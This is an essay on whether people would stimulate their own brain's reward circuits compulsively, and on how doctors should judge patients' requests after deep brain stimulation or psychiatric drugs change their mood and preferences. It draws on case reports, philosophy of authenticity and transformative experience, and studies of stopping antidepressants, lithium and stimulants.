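The rats that ignored food have encouraged the belief that anyone who could stimulate the right spot in their brain would do so until they collapsed. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with "people who demand more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, part of that system, replied that he and his colleagues had never seen even mild mania in these patients. He said the worst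 reaction to too high a current was a tingling, as if the patient had drunk too much coffee.

Rats press especially hard to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres, so Schläpfer's experience does count against the belief. But rats get a burst each time they press a lever, whereas his patients received a steady current at a strength their doctors chose. It is also uncertain how much the current helped them. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that some patients relapsed quickly when the stimulation stopped and recovered when it resumed, but long randomised trials have not yet shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation.

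Older work gives a better idea of how often stimulation feels good enough that patients want more. Delgado summarises a study of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. Their doctors had implanted 643 electrode contacts, mainly in the front of the brain.

| Response to stimulation | Contacts | Share of all contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 | 56% |
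| Good mood with slight euphoria; sometimes wanted more | 31 | 5% |
| Strong euphoria; laughed out loud and wanted more | 8 | 1% |
| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction; wanted no more for a while | 3 | under 1% |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 | 6% |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | about 200 | 31% |

An electrode in a random part of this region was therefore far more likely to frighten or sadden a patient than to delight him. Strong pleasure did occur, and Berridge and Kringelbach, who doubt the famous cases, accept that some electrodes may cause it. One of Delgado's patients, a woman of 36 with epilepsy, giggled and told him that she enjoyed the sensation "very much". Even a very pleasant current does not always lead to endless pressing. At three of the contacts, the patients were satisfied after a while and stopped.

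Modern patients also respond to stimulation in different ways. Berridge and Kringelbach report that patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens usually couldn't tell whether the current was on, although one woman suddenly mentioned that she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* is based on interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had felt unusually elated for about two days after a change in stimulation settings. Two found it a bit too much, but most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted, which is very different from pressing a button every seven seconds. Nautilus describes another patient who asked his neurologist to make him a little happier.

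It seems false that people in general would keep pressing endlessly, but it may be nearly true of a few people with electrodes in particular places, since the woman with the dial kept going for years. B-19's case doesn't show whether he would have kept going, because Heath ended the session before B-19 chose to stop.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Patients can develop compulsive self-stimulation only if they have an electrode in a place where the current is rewarding and are free to set that current as they like. Most people with brain implants never had that opportunity, so we would learn very little about how rare the compulsion is by dividing the few known cases by the number of people with implants.

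Suppose that 10,000 people have implants, that one in a hundred of them has an electrode where stimulation is rewarding, and that one in twenty of those can control the current freely. That leaves five people who could stimulate themselves compulsively. If one of them does, the rate is one in 10,000 among everyone with an implant, but one in five among those who had the opportunity. I made up these numbers to show how large the error could be; the real ones are unknown.

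The share of electrodes that are rewarding is hard to estimate even roughly. Delgado's eight strongly euphoric contacts were about 1 per cent of the total, but each patient had about ten contacts, so as many as 8 of the 65 patients may have had a euphoric one. Surgeons today also aim at different places, usually to treat tremor, pain or depression. An electrode's location doesn't reliably predict its effects, since few people would have expected erotic sensations from stimulating a relay for touch and pain. And if an electrode can produce wanting with little pleasure, counting the euphoric contacts will miss some of the dangerous ones.

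Even fewer patients can control the current themselves. Doctors normally choose the voltage, and they can sometimes end euphoria caused by the stimulation by adjusting the settings, according to *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*. Morgan's patient could switch his device on and off. The woman in Portenoy's report had a dial, but she still tampered with the device to get past its limits.

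The number of cases is also uncertain, because journals publish striking ones and a patient who enjoys his stimulator has little reason to mention it. In one survey, 67 per cent of specialist Parkinson's centres had seen new impulse-control disorders after brain surgery, but only 13 per cent consistently used formal tools to screen for them.

For dopamine dysregulation syndrome, we have a much better idea of how many people could have taken extra doses, because patients who take these drugs at home can usually swallow another tablet. Most apparently don't make a habit of it. Even on Liang's high estimate, about four in five patients had not developed the syndrome after five years. This is the best available evidence that access to a rewarding drug is not enough to make most people escalate their dose.

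The rate may not be as low with electrodes, because tablets act slowly and a prescription limits the supply. Tablets and electrodes may also reward the brain by different routes, so a patient who has no trouble with his tablets might still overuse an electrode. Pallikaras and Shizgal explain that electrical pulses mainly excite fibres that don't carry dopamine. Researchers long assumed that these fibres were rewarding because they activated dopamine neurons further along. But a drug that prolongs the action of dopamine had different effects on how hard rats worked for electrical stimulation and how hard they worked for light that activated the dopamine neurons directly. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore favour a model in which the two signals travel separately and converge only later, where the brain evaluates and pursues rewards.

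## Judging a change from before and from after

When the woman with the dial demanded her stimulator back, her relatives would not have learned much by asking what she really wanted, because the current may have been shaping her answer. Any tool that changes what people want raises a milder form of this problem. A smoker who locks her cigarettes in a box can judge the box by the desires she had when she bought it. But if she takes a drug that makes her calmer, she will already be calmer when she decides whether taking it was a good idea, and that may influence her answer.

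Suppose a pill for giving up smoking also makes people calmer. A doctor asks a smoker how she feels about becoming calmer, once before she starts the pill and again a year later. Her two answers can combine in four ways.

| | A year later she approves | A year later she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand she approves | Satisfaction: she hoped to be calmer and is glad of it | Regret: she hoped to be calmer and now feels dull |
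| Beforehand she objects | Conversion: she dreaded losing her edge and no longer misses it | Rejection: she dreaded losing her edge and still resents it |

Satisfaction and rejection are fairly easy to judge. Regret usually suggests that she misjudged what calm would be like, though the pill might also have made her harder to please. Conversion is the hardest to judge because it has two different explanations. She may have discovered that she was wrong to dread calm, or the pill may have removed whatever would have made her object.

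Patients with brain implants seldom fit neatly into the table, because their judgment from before the change is often missing. Before surgery, doctors ask about the symptoms a patient hopes to lose, but they can hardly ask about changes that nobody expects. A doctor can, however, switch an electrode off and ask the patient about the change then.

### Two patients who wanted to stay happy

Nautilus gives a full account of the man who asked his neurologist to make him a little happier. He was a 33-year-old German who had suffered for years from severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat rituals. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had helped. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

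| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts (the agreed setting) | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy he could barely control. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also spare the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in and agreed to return for check-ups, but soon stopped coming.

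His request deserves more weight than one made during ecstasy. He made it at a setting where he felt roughly normal, a day after trying 4 volts, and he had already found 5 volts too much, so he wasn't simply asking for as much current as possible. On the other hand, he had tried 4 volts only during a test, and he may have been craving the high he remembered. He approved of the change beforehand, but Synofzik refused, so nobody found out whether he would have been satisfied with it or regretted it.

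Synofzik and two colleagues, who published the case in 2012, argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to. Patients don't set their own pacemakers either. An objection raised in Nautilus is that few laypeople understand heartbeats, whereas everyone is an expert on their own disposition. That is fair for a person's current mood, but this man was asking for weeks of a mood he had sampled only briefly, so he had little expertise in it.

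Synofzik and his colleagues objected to using an electrode to make someone happier because nobody had shown it to be beneficial, and because the system costs about $20,000 and the operation another $50,000 to $100,000. They did not think it was necessarily wrong. The expense is a good reason not to operate on healthy people who would like to be happier, but a much weaker reason not to turn up an implant that a patient already has.

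The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described a harder case to a Dutch newspaper in 2007. He had treated a young woman with OCD, and at one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy, although her compulsions were no better. She begged him to leave it as it was. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched it off. He told the newspaper that doctors should not get into the business of trading happiness.

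In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (2011), the ethicist Maartje Schermer finds this reason insufficient on its own. Whether happiness is a doctor's business depends on what health is. If health means functioning normally for the species, the woman was no healthier. But the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals, and being happy could well be one of hers. Doctors also prescribe beta blockers for stage fright. Schermer thinks a doctor may still decline, because neurosurgical skill is scarce and doctors have no special knowledge of how people should live. That permits Denys to refuse, but whether he should have depends on whether the setting was good for the woman and whether her request was really her own.

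### Was the happiness good for her?

According to hedonism, it obviously was. Schermer rejects hedonism, citing Nozick's experience machine. She adds that happiness means something only when a person has a reason for it, and that this woman's happiness had only a cause. She prefers the philosopher L. W. Sumner's theory that a person's life goes well when she is satisfied with it, knows the truth about it, and judges it by her own values.

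Schermer thinks the woman would probably not meet these conditions. Once she understood that an electrode was producing her mood and that her compulsions were as disabling as ever, she would likely conclude that the current added little to her life, and continuing it would be like living an illusion.

This is a prediction about what the woman would think, and her behavior gives it little support. She knew about the electrodes, and presumably knew that she was still performing her rituals, yet she asked to keep the setting. It is also unclear what the illusion would be, since someone in Nozick's machine is wrong about where she is and what she is doing, while Denys's patient felt better about her life and could still see it accurately.

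Schermer allows an exception. An informed patient who would otherwise be miserable as well as disabled might prefer the artificial happiness, and then it would improve her life. Schermer considers this unlikely, but surgeons offer such implants for OCD only when other treatments have failed, so the exception may cover most of the patients who could make the request.

The happiness might also have been the start of a mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy that stimulation can cause. Schermer warns that this diagnosis makes a patient's feelings too easy to dismiss. Still, if the woman was becoming manic, that would affect what she could expect from the setting, and she couldn't know from a brief spell of happiness whether it would last or grow out of control.

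### Was the request her own?

A doctor might also refuse on the grounds that the current has distorted the patient's judgment. Doctors usually require that a patient can understand her situation and weigh her options before they treat her as competent to decide, and Schermer sees no sign that this woman could not. A more difficult possibility is that the current had given her preferences that were not really hers.

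Schermer's answer follows the philosophers David DeGrazia, Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who consider a new trait or outlook authentic if, after the change, the person identifies with it and both understands and approves of how it came about. Schermer notes that another work, by Merkel and colleagues, instead requires the patient to approve of the change before it happens.

These two rules differ on conversion. If the smoker dreaded calm and now enjoys it, her calm is authentic by Schermer's rule and inauthentic by the rival one. Requiring approval in advance seems too strict, because it would make every pleasant surprise inauthentic. If an electrode meant to stop a patient's tremor also lifted her depression, to her delight, she would have to regard her good mood as inauthentic.

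Schermer's rule has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy. *Transformative Experience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will destroy his ideals, and he tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The rich man he becomes may well be content and may know exactly how he changed. By Schermer's rule, his new outlook would then be authentic, even though he feared this change when he was young.

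Schermer adds that even an autonomous request does not oblige a doctor to act, since respect for autonomy lets patients refuse treatment but doesn't entitle them to any treatment they want. This argument is strong when someone asks for an operation, but weaker for Denys's patient, who asked Denys to leave the settings alone. Schermer nevertheless concludes that stopping the treatment was probably justified.

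Her rule also requires a later self who is able to judge. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch case report by Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who lost that ability. Three years after doctors implanted his electrodes, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, he regained his insight, but his movement became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They could find no setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility.

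He could therefore live in a nursing home, clear-headed and bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic and able to move. His doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation, despite the mania, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

He accepted mania because he wanted to move, not because he wanted to be manic. The case shows how much change to their own mind a person may tolerate for the sake of something else. Other people would choose differently. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, the philosopher Walter Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who had a painful cancer of the mouth for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end of his life because he preferred torment to a clouded mind.

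Glannon compares the man's choice to an advance directive, in which people state how they want doctors to treat them once they can no longer decide. Unlike a person with dementia, whose decline is gradual and permanent, this man lost his competence as soon as the stimulator was switched on and could regain it when it was switched off. Glannon infers that his doctors should offer to switch it off from time to time and ask him to choose again. If he had competently refused such reviews in advance, they would have to respect that too.

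Glannon argues that neither desperation nor mild depression by itself makes a person incompetent. That seems right, but there is still some reason to worry that a bedridden man is too desperate to choose well. Switching off a stimulator brings the illness back, so the patient has to judge the treatment while suffering from what it was meant to relieve.

### What patients want once they have lived with a device

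A psychiatrist in Brisbane interviewed ten patients whose mood or behaviour had changed after brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and spoke to their husbands and wives separately. By then doctors had adjusted the current and the troublesome symptoms had gone. One patient, a retired government administrator of 64, had become crude and irritable, bet on sports, and bought a sports car in an online auction. He put his urges down to boredom and his own free will. He said his brain was simply more active and he wouldn't want it any other way, "so woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". He was no longer on his worst setting when he said this, but the stimulation was still on.

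Another man had started drinking heavily and assaulted his wife after his doctors increased the current. He told the interviewer, "that wasn't me at all." But his wife said he disliked having the current turned down because he had come to enjoy the energy. She thought it was almost an addiction. He apparently disowned what the high setting had made him do but still wanted the feeling it gave him.

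Patients and spouses often blamed the device for behaviour they disliked, and saw extra energy or generosity as the patient's old self coming back. This is a problem for Schermer's rule, because a patient who identifies with a change may be telling us little more than that he likes it. The patients and spouses also said they would choose the surgery again, but they were judging the whole treatment, including the better movement, rather than the change in personality.

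These ten were exceptional because the researchers picked them from a group of 91 for their psychiatric symptoms. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) studied more typical patients, 52 consecutive people with Parkinson's disease who came for surgery at a large American centre. Each patient marked on a line from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings, before the operation and again three and six months after it.

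Patients wanted significantly less control once they had the device, although the researchers had expected them to want more. They also felt more in control of their lives in general. Among the 39 patients with a full set of interview recordings, the share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49 per cent before surgery to 31 per cent six months afterwards. The share who gave reasons for wanting none rose from 54 to 77 per cent (some gave reasons on both sides). Their reasons for wanting none were that they trusted the team and were satisfied with how the stimulator was working, and many feared that they might harm themselves or break it.

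This is good evidence that people with implants do not generally come to want to control the settings themselves. It is much weaker evidence about electrodes that feel good, because these patients were receiving a current meant to steady their movements. They also couldn't change the settings, only switch the device on or off. Several patients who had called this no control before surgery were calling it primary control by the end, so part of the decline may come from a change in what they meant by control.

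Nothing in the study suggests that the current impaired anyone's judgment. Most people who changed their minds seem to have done so because they learned how the device worked and how far they could rely on the people adjusting it. Many conversions probably come from ordinary learning like this.

### Choosing to become someone else

The ten couples in Brisbane had all attended a one-hour session on the possible psychiatric effects before surgery, and almost all still felt unprepared. One wife compared the experience to childbirth, which you have to go through yourself however much you prepare. The philosopher L. A. Paul bases a general argument on this kind of ignorance, and having a child is one of her main examples.

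An experience is transformative, as Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, defines it, if you can't know what it is like until you have it and if it changes what you care about most. She imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, but they tell you that you can't understand the appeal until you have done it. The problem can be set out in four steps:

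1. The usual way to make a big personal choice is to imagine what each option would be like for you and decide how much you would value it.
2. You can't know what a transformative experience will be like, so you can't value that option in this way.
3. The experience will also change your preferences, so even if you could foresee the result, you would not know whether to judge it by your present preferences or your future ones.
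4. Therefore, if your choice depends on what the new life would be like, you can't make it rationally in the usual way.

Asking people who have already changed may not solve this problem. Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, imagine a randomised trial in which a vampire bites half of a group of students. Few of the students wanted to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, all the bitten students say that their lives are richer, and none wishes to go back. The bite may have revealed a preference they always had, or it may have replaced their preferences with a vampire's, and their answers would be the same either way. A trial of a drug that altered temperament could have the same problem. If every patient approved afterwards, that alone would not show whether the drug had suited the preferences they already had or replaced them.

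The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several replies to Paul's argument. One uses the example of a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what it is like. It would be sensible to look. Another is that a person whose present life is bad enough can reasonably choose a change without knowing how it will feel. Paul answers that these people are not choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that in a personal decision we should rely on our own valuation rather than other people's testimony. This defends her argument by narrowing it. The argument still applies to a healthy person choosing a new temperament, but it has much less force for someone like Leentjens's patient, who was choosing between two bad lives and had already lived both.

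The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to solve the problem of changing preferences by giving weight to each of a person's selves. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the smoker rates life with her present temperament at 6 out of 10 and a calmer life at 4, but that once calm she would rate the calmer life at 9. She gives her present self a share *w* of the weight and her future self the rest. Taking the pill then scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*). Staying as she is scores 6, because her preferences would not change. The pill scores higher whenever *w* is below 0.6.

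The sum is easy to compute, but she still has to choose *w*, which is the original problem again. Paul objects that the method treats a future self as another person with a vote. The method also assumes that the calm woman's 9 and the anxious woman's 6 are on the same scale. The Tübingen ratings are open to a similar doubt, since a current that raised a man's happiness rating to 10 might also have changed what he would call a 10.

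People may also approve of whichever path they take. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the idea that law and policy should make people better off by their own judgment. They argue that this standard gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. The smoker might be equally glad of her choice whether she takes the pill or refuses it. This is roughly what we would expect if, as De Brigard suggests, people are averse to leaving the life they know.

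### Asking the person in both states

Unlike someone who becomes a vampire, a patient with an electrode can often go back. Some effects of stimulation vanish within moments. Helen Mayberg's first patient with depression felt a sudden lightness in the operating theatre, as if she had noticed the first shoots of spring, and according to Nautilus it disappeared as soon as the current went off. A doctor can therefore ask such a patient whether she wants the setting while it is on and again while it is off, then ask both questions again after longer trials. Schermer thinks approval in both states would be reassuring, although by her rule later approval is enough.

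Asking twice largely removes the ignorance that Paul describes, because someone who has lived with both settings knows what each is like. Her two answers may still differ. If she wants the happy setting only while it is on, the current is probably producing her approval. Her request is harder to dismiss if she still asks for the setting a week after it is turned off.

A patient's judgment after the stimulation stops could still mislead. Glannon mentions reports of rebound depression in patients whose stimulators were turned off, and a patient with rebound depression would be comparing the happy setting with something worse than her original condition. She may also crave the current, as the woman with the dial did during her breaks, and some people on lithium miss the highs of mania. A doctor could wait for any rebound to pass and then ask whether she would want a treatment that removed her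 craving for the current. An unwilling addict would say yes, but someone who had calmly concluded that her life went better with the current would have less reason to.

None of this works for an irreversible change, and it works only in part for Leentjens's patient, whose approval while manic would have counted for little. It would have worked well for Denys's patient. He had already switched her device off, so he only needed to wait a week and ask whether she still wanted it back on.

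## Psychiatric drugs that alter mood and personality

Someone who takes a psychiatric drug can stop taking it without needing a neurologist to switch it off. Many people do stop, for different reasons. Some have a side effect such as nausea, and would gladly keep the drug's effect on their mood if they could avoid it. Others have recovered, or think they have, and see no further need for treatment. Only a third group rejects the change the drug is meant to make. Lithium, for example, steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder, who swing between depression and mania, and a patient may give it up because she misses the highs.

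### How many people stop antidepressants

*Real-world effects of antidepressants for depressive disorder in primary care* (De Crescenzo, De Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) used English medical records from 1998 to 2020 to follow 673,177 adults who began an antidepressant after a first diagnosis of depression. Most took a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), the class that includes Prozac. Within two months, 38.6 per cent had dropped out of treatment, compared with about 26 per cent in clinical trials. Within a year, 87.7 per cent had dropped out.

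The yearly figure overstates how many people stopped taking antidepressants. De Crescenzo and colleagues counted as dropouts people who went more than 30 days between prescriptions, but also those who switched to another antidepressant or added a second drug.

Side effects explain only about one in seven dropouts, at both two months and a year. Recovery probably doesn't explain most of the others, because the average score on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell from 17.1 to 12.9 over the year, and 12.9 still indicates moderate depression. But recovery may be more common than the average suggests, since patients who feel well have little reason to fill in another questionnaire. The records can't show how many patients disliked what the drug did to their feelings.

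*Understanding antidepressant change patterns in the UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers in a large British health database, infers why people stopped taking an antidepressant from how soon they stopped. Among people with depression, 9 per cent had at least one early stop and 12 per cent had at least one late stop. The study attributes early stops to side effects and late stops to the drug not working, but a patient whose drug worked and who slowly came to dislike the result would presumably also stop late.

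### Feeling less

The emotional change that patients most often complain of is blunting, a weakening of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. They describe being numb or detached, unable to cry, or no longer caring about things they used to care about. In *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, Goodwin, Price and colleagues surveyed 669 people in Canada, the United States and Britain who were taking a single antidepressant, and 46 per cent reported blunting.

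Recent estimates of emotional blunting are similar or higher. In *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences*, Chadbunchachai, Vadhanavikkit and colleagues (2026) found it in 55.6 per cent of 106 patients on antidepressants at a Thai hospital. In *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, De las Cuevas (2026) puts the usual range at about 40 to over 60 per cent. He also mentions an international survey that found 71 per cent, but warns that people who feel blunted may be more likely to answer such surveys.

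Many patients don't mind blunting. When Goodwin and colleagues asked the 310 people with blunting to rate its effect on their daily lives, 37 per cent rated it negative, 38 per cent positive and 25 per cent neutral. Feeling less may be a considerable improvement for someone who has spent months in despair. People with more severe blunting tended to rate it worse.

These ratings are probably too favourable, because the survey included only people who were still taking the drug and missed anyone who had hated the effect enough to stop. Half of those with blunting had been on antidepressants for seven years or more.

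Depression can also numb people, so the drug may not cause all of the blunting. In the Thai study, 66 per cent of patients who were still depressed reported blunting, against 45.3 per cent of those in remission. Goodwin and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with a longer questionnaire on blunting. Treated patients with few remaining symptoms of depression scored 35 on average, and people who had recovered and stopped their antidepressants scored 26. This comparison is biased towards showing an effect of the drug, because only treated patients who had already reported blunting filled in the questionnaire, whereas the recovered group included people with and without it.

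A better test is to give the drug to people who have never been depressed. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023), 32 healthy people took the SSRI escitalopram for about 26 days and 34 others took a placebo. They then played games in which they learned by trial and error which choices were usually rewarded. Those on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

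Langley and colleagues traced this to reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly the values a person has learned affect her choices. In a simple version of such a model, someone who has learned that one option is worth *a* and another is worth *b* picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *b*))), where *s* is her sensitivity. If, for illustration, the options are worth 0.7 and 0.3, she picks the better one 88 per cent of the time at a sensitivity of 5 and 73 per cent of the time at 2.5. She has learned the same values in both cases, but they affect her choices less when her sensitivity is lower. In one of the games, the drug lowered the volunteers' sensitivity but had no clear effect on how fast they learned.

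That seems quite close to what patients mean when they say they don't care. But the volunteers on escitalopram answered the questionnaires much as the placebo group did, apart from reporting some sexual difficulties, and only 53 per cent of them guessed they were on the drug. An SSRI can apparently make a person less responsive to rewards without the person noticing much difference.

Findings differ on how SSRIs affect learning from reward and punishment. Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, gave volunteers from the same project another game and found that those on escitalopram learned less from losing money. Earlier experiments found that people learned more from punishment and less from reward after a week on an SSRI, and learned better from both after two weeks.

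How often blunting makes people stop taking an antidepressant is also uncertain. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I* reports on a survey of 752 adults in Brazil, Canada and Spain who had blunting and were using an antidepressant. Of these, 39 per cent said they had considered stopping, or had already stopped, because of the drug's emotional side effects. That figure counts people who only considered stopping together with those who stopped, and the survey left out people who had given up antidepressants altogether.

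In the same survey, 40 per cent agreed that the drug seemed to make them "just not care about things that should matter to me". These patients were complaining that they lacked desires they wanted to have, but their answers don't show whether they objected to a side effect or to the intended change. Researchers could ask them whether they would take a drug that dulled only their distress, but none of these surveys included that question. A patient who said yes would be objecting to a side effect, while one who also wanted her capacity for grief back would be rejecting part of what the drug is for.

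### More oneself, or less

Antidepressants also seem to alter lasting traits. Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Personality change during depression treatment*, randomly assigned 240 patients with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. They measured extraversion and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. Such changes are hard to interpret because depressed people describe themselves gloomily, so anyone who recovers may appear to have a new personality.

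Tang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing patients whose depression had improved equally. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. The ratios are so large partly because the placebo group's traits hardly changed. Its depression scores fell substantially, by 1.2 standard deviations, but its neuroticism fell by only 0.18. Recovery alone therefore does little to change how people describe their personalities.

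The change in personality may be part of how the drug works. When Tang and colleagues controlled for the fall in neuroticism, paroxetine no longer relieved depression significantly better than the placebo did. Among patients who had responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism had fallen further were less likely to relapse. If so, a patient who stops taking the drug because she doesn't like her calmer personality is giving up part of what treats her depression.

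Other trials give mixed support. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* reports that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo, even after allowing for changes in the psychological symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, a trial in healthy relatives of depressed patients, found no major direct effect on neuroticism. But those volunteers weren't very neurotic, so their scores had little room to fall. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients on escitalopram became less neurotic and less impulsive within six weeks. The comparison group received psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and their traits changed too, so the trial can't separate either drug's effect from the effect of recovery.

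The psychiatrist Peter Kramer made such changes famous in his 1993 book *Listening to Prozac*. A patient he called Tess recovered from depression on Prozac and also became more confident and sociable than she had ever been. Some months after she stopped taking the drug, she told him that she no longer felt like herself. She regarded the person she was on Prozac as her real self, even though she had lived nearly her whole life without it.

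Other patients have the opposite experience. De las Cuevas reports that those who dislike blunting often say they feel less like themselves, while others welcome the relief from overwhelming emotion. Kramer chose which patients to write about, so we can't tell from his book how common Tess's reaction is. Her case does show that a person can identify with a trait she acquired from a drug, though the surveys show that many people don't.

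De las Cuevas adds that the same person may change her mind about numbness. It can protect her during an acute depression, but years later, when she is well and still taking the drug, it can seem like a barrier between her and her life. She may have been right to accept it and also right to regret it later, because the misery that made it worth having has gone.

### Lithium and the missing highs

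Mania can be ruinous, but it can also be enjoyable, particularly in its milder form, hypomania. Lithium prevents both, but many patients take it irregularly or not at all. *Lithium side effects and toxicity* puts average non-adherence at over 40 per cent, and *Genome-Wide Association Study of Lithium-Induced Dry Mouth in Bipolar I Disorder* puts it at 44.7 per cent.

Öhlund, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder*, examined the records of 873 patients in northern Sweden, 54 per cent of whom had stopped lithium at least once with the intention of stopping for good. Two reviewers assessed the reasons for each stop, and the team noted whether the patient or the doctor had initiated it. Truedson, Vallianatou and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times*, used a similar method to study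 123 patients in London who had stopped at least three times. The table shows the main reasons in both studies. A stop could have more than one reason.

| Recorded reason | Sweden, all 561 stops | Sweden, 334 stops begun by patients | London, 123 first stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 62% | 62% | 20% (physical only) |
| Lithium didn't seem to work | 21% | 21% | 3% |
| Refused the drug | 6% | 10% | 4% |
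| Emotional blunting | 6% | 9% | 4% (sedation or numbness) |
| Felt well | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Disputed the diagnosis | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Suspected psychiatric reason, not specified | No such category | No such category | 51% |

Neither study has a category for patients who stopped because they missed the highs. Clinicians know of this reason, since *Validation of the Portuguese version of the Lithium Attitudes Questionnaire (LAQ)* describes a questionnaire with a separate score for missing hypomanic episodes. In the Swedish records, such patients would most likely be among those who refused the drug, felt well or complained of blunting. These groups account for at most 27 per cent of the cases in which the patient chose to stop. Even if all those patients missed the highs, this reason would be less than half as common as side effects. It could be much more common than doubt about the diagnosis,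 or very rare.

That ceiling assumes patients told their doctors the truth. A patient who wants his mania back has good reason to complain of a side effect such as diarrhoea instead, because his doctor will take it seriously. The doctors' views may also have influenced the records. *Lithium side effects and toxicity* suggests that clinicians attach more importance to side effects than patients do, and that mental slowing may matter more than the total number of side effects. In a five-year study of 402 patients, only 28 per cent blamed adverse reactions for stopping early.

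The Swedish records are nevertheless the best evidence here for separating the reasons, because they distinguish side effects from feeling well and patients' decisions from doctors'. Patients cited blunting in 29 of the stops they began, and doctors cited it in two of theirs. Doctors were much more likely to stop lithium because of a blood test that suggested kidney damage. Among first stops, half of the patients who cited blunting had taken lithium for at least 1.8 years, compared with about four months for nausea. Perhaps people need to be well for a while before they notice the blunting.

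The London records are much less useful for this purpose. Truedson and colleagues classed the reasons for 77 per cent of first stops as psychiatric, but most of these had no specific explanation in the notes. The researchers suspected the illness, or a lack of insight into it, when a patient had simply stopped taking lithium or coming to the clinic, for instance. Some of those patients may have had a considered objection to the drug that nobody wrote down.

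About 84 per cent of first restarts of lithium followed a relapse, most often into mania, and 73 per cent of the patients were in hospital at the time. Going back on the drug therefore doesn't show that patients had come to approve of it either.

Feeling well is an especially unreliable reason to stop taking a drug, because the patient may be well only as long as she takes it. *Medication non-adherence in re-admitted patients at a psychiatry hospital* quotes a 26-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who had thought she could stop the pills at any point once they made her feel better. She later called that decision ignorant. But interviews with readmitted patients leave out people who stopped because they had recovered and then stayed well.

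### Stimulants and days off

Stimulants such as Ritalin, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), last three or four hours as a short-acting tablet and at most eight as a slow-release one, so a child who takes one for school is usually back to her unmedicated state by the evening. She can compare the two states every day, which someone on an antidepressant or lithium can't do.

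Singh (2012), in *Not robots*, interviewed 151 children aged 9 to 14 in the United States and Britain. Some took stimulants for ADHD, some had ADHD but took no medication, and some had no diagnosis. She asked those who had taken the drugs whether they felt like a different person on medication, and which version was the real one. Most said they were the same person either way. A 14-year-old boy said the drug couldn't turn him into "a Ben or a Tom". Many of the children described stimulants as supporting their own moral effort, which critics had worried the drugs would bypass. One compared ADHD to a roadblock that forced him to go the wrong way, and said the medicine removed the block but he could still choose the wrong road.

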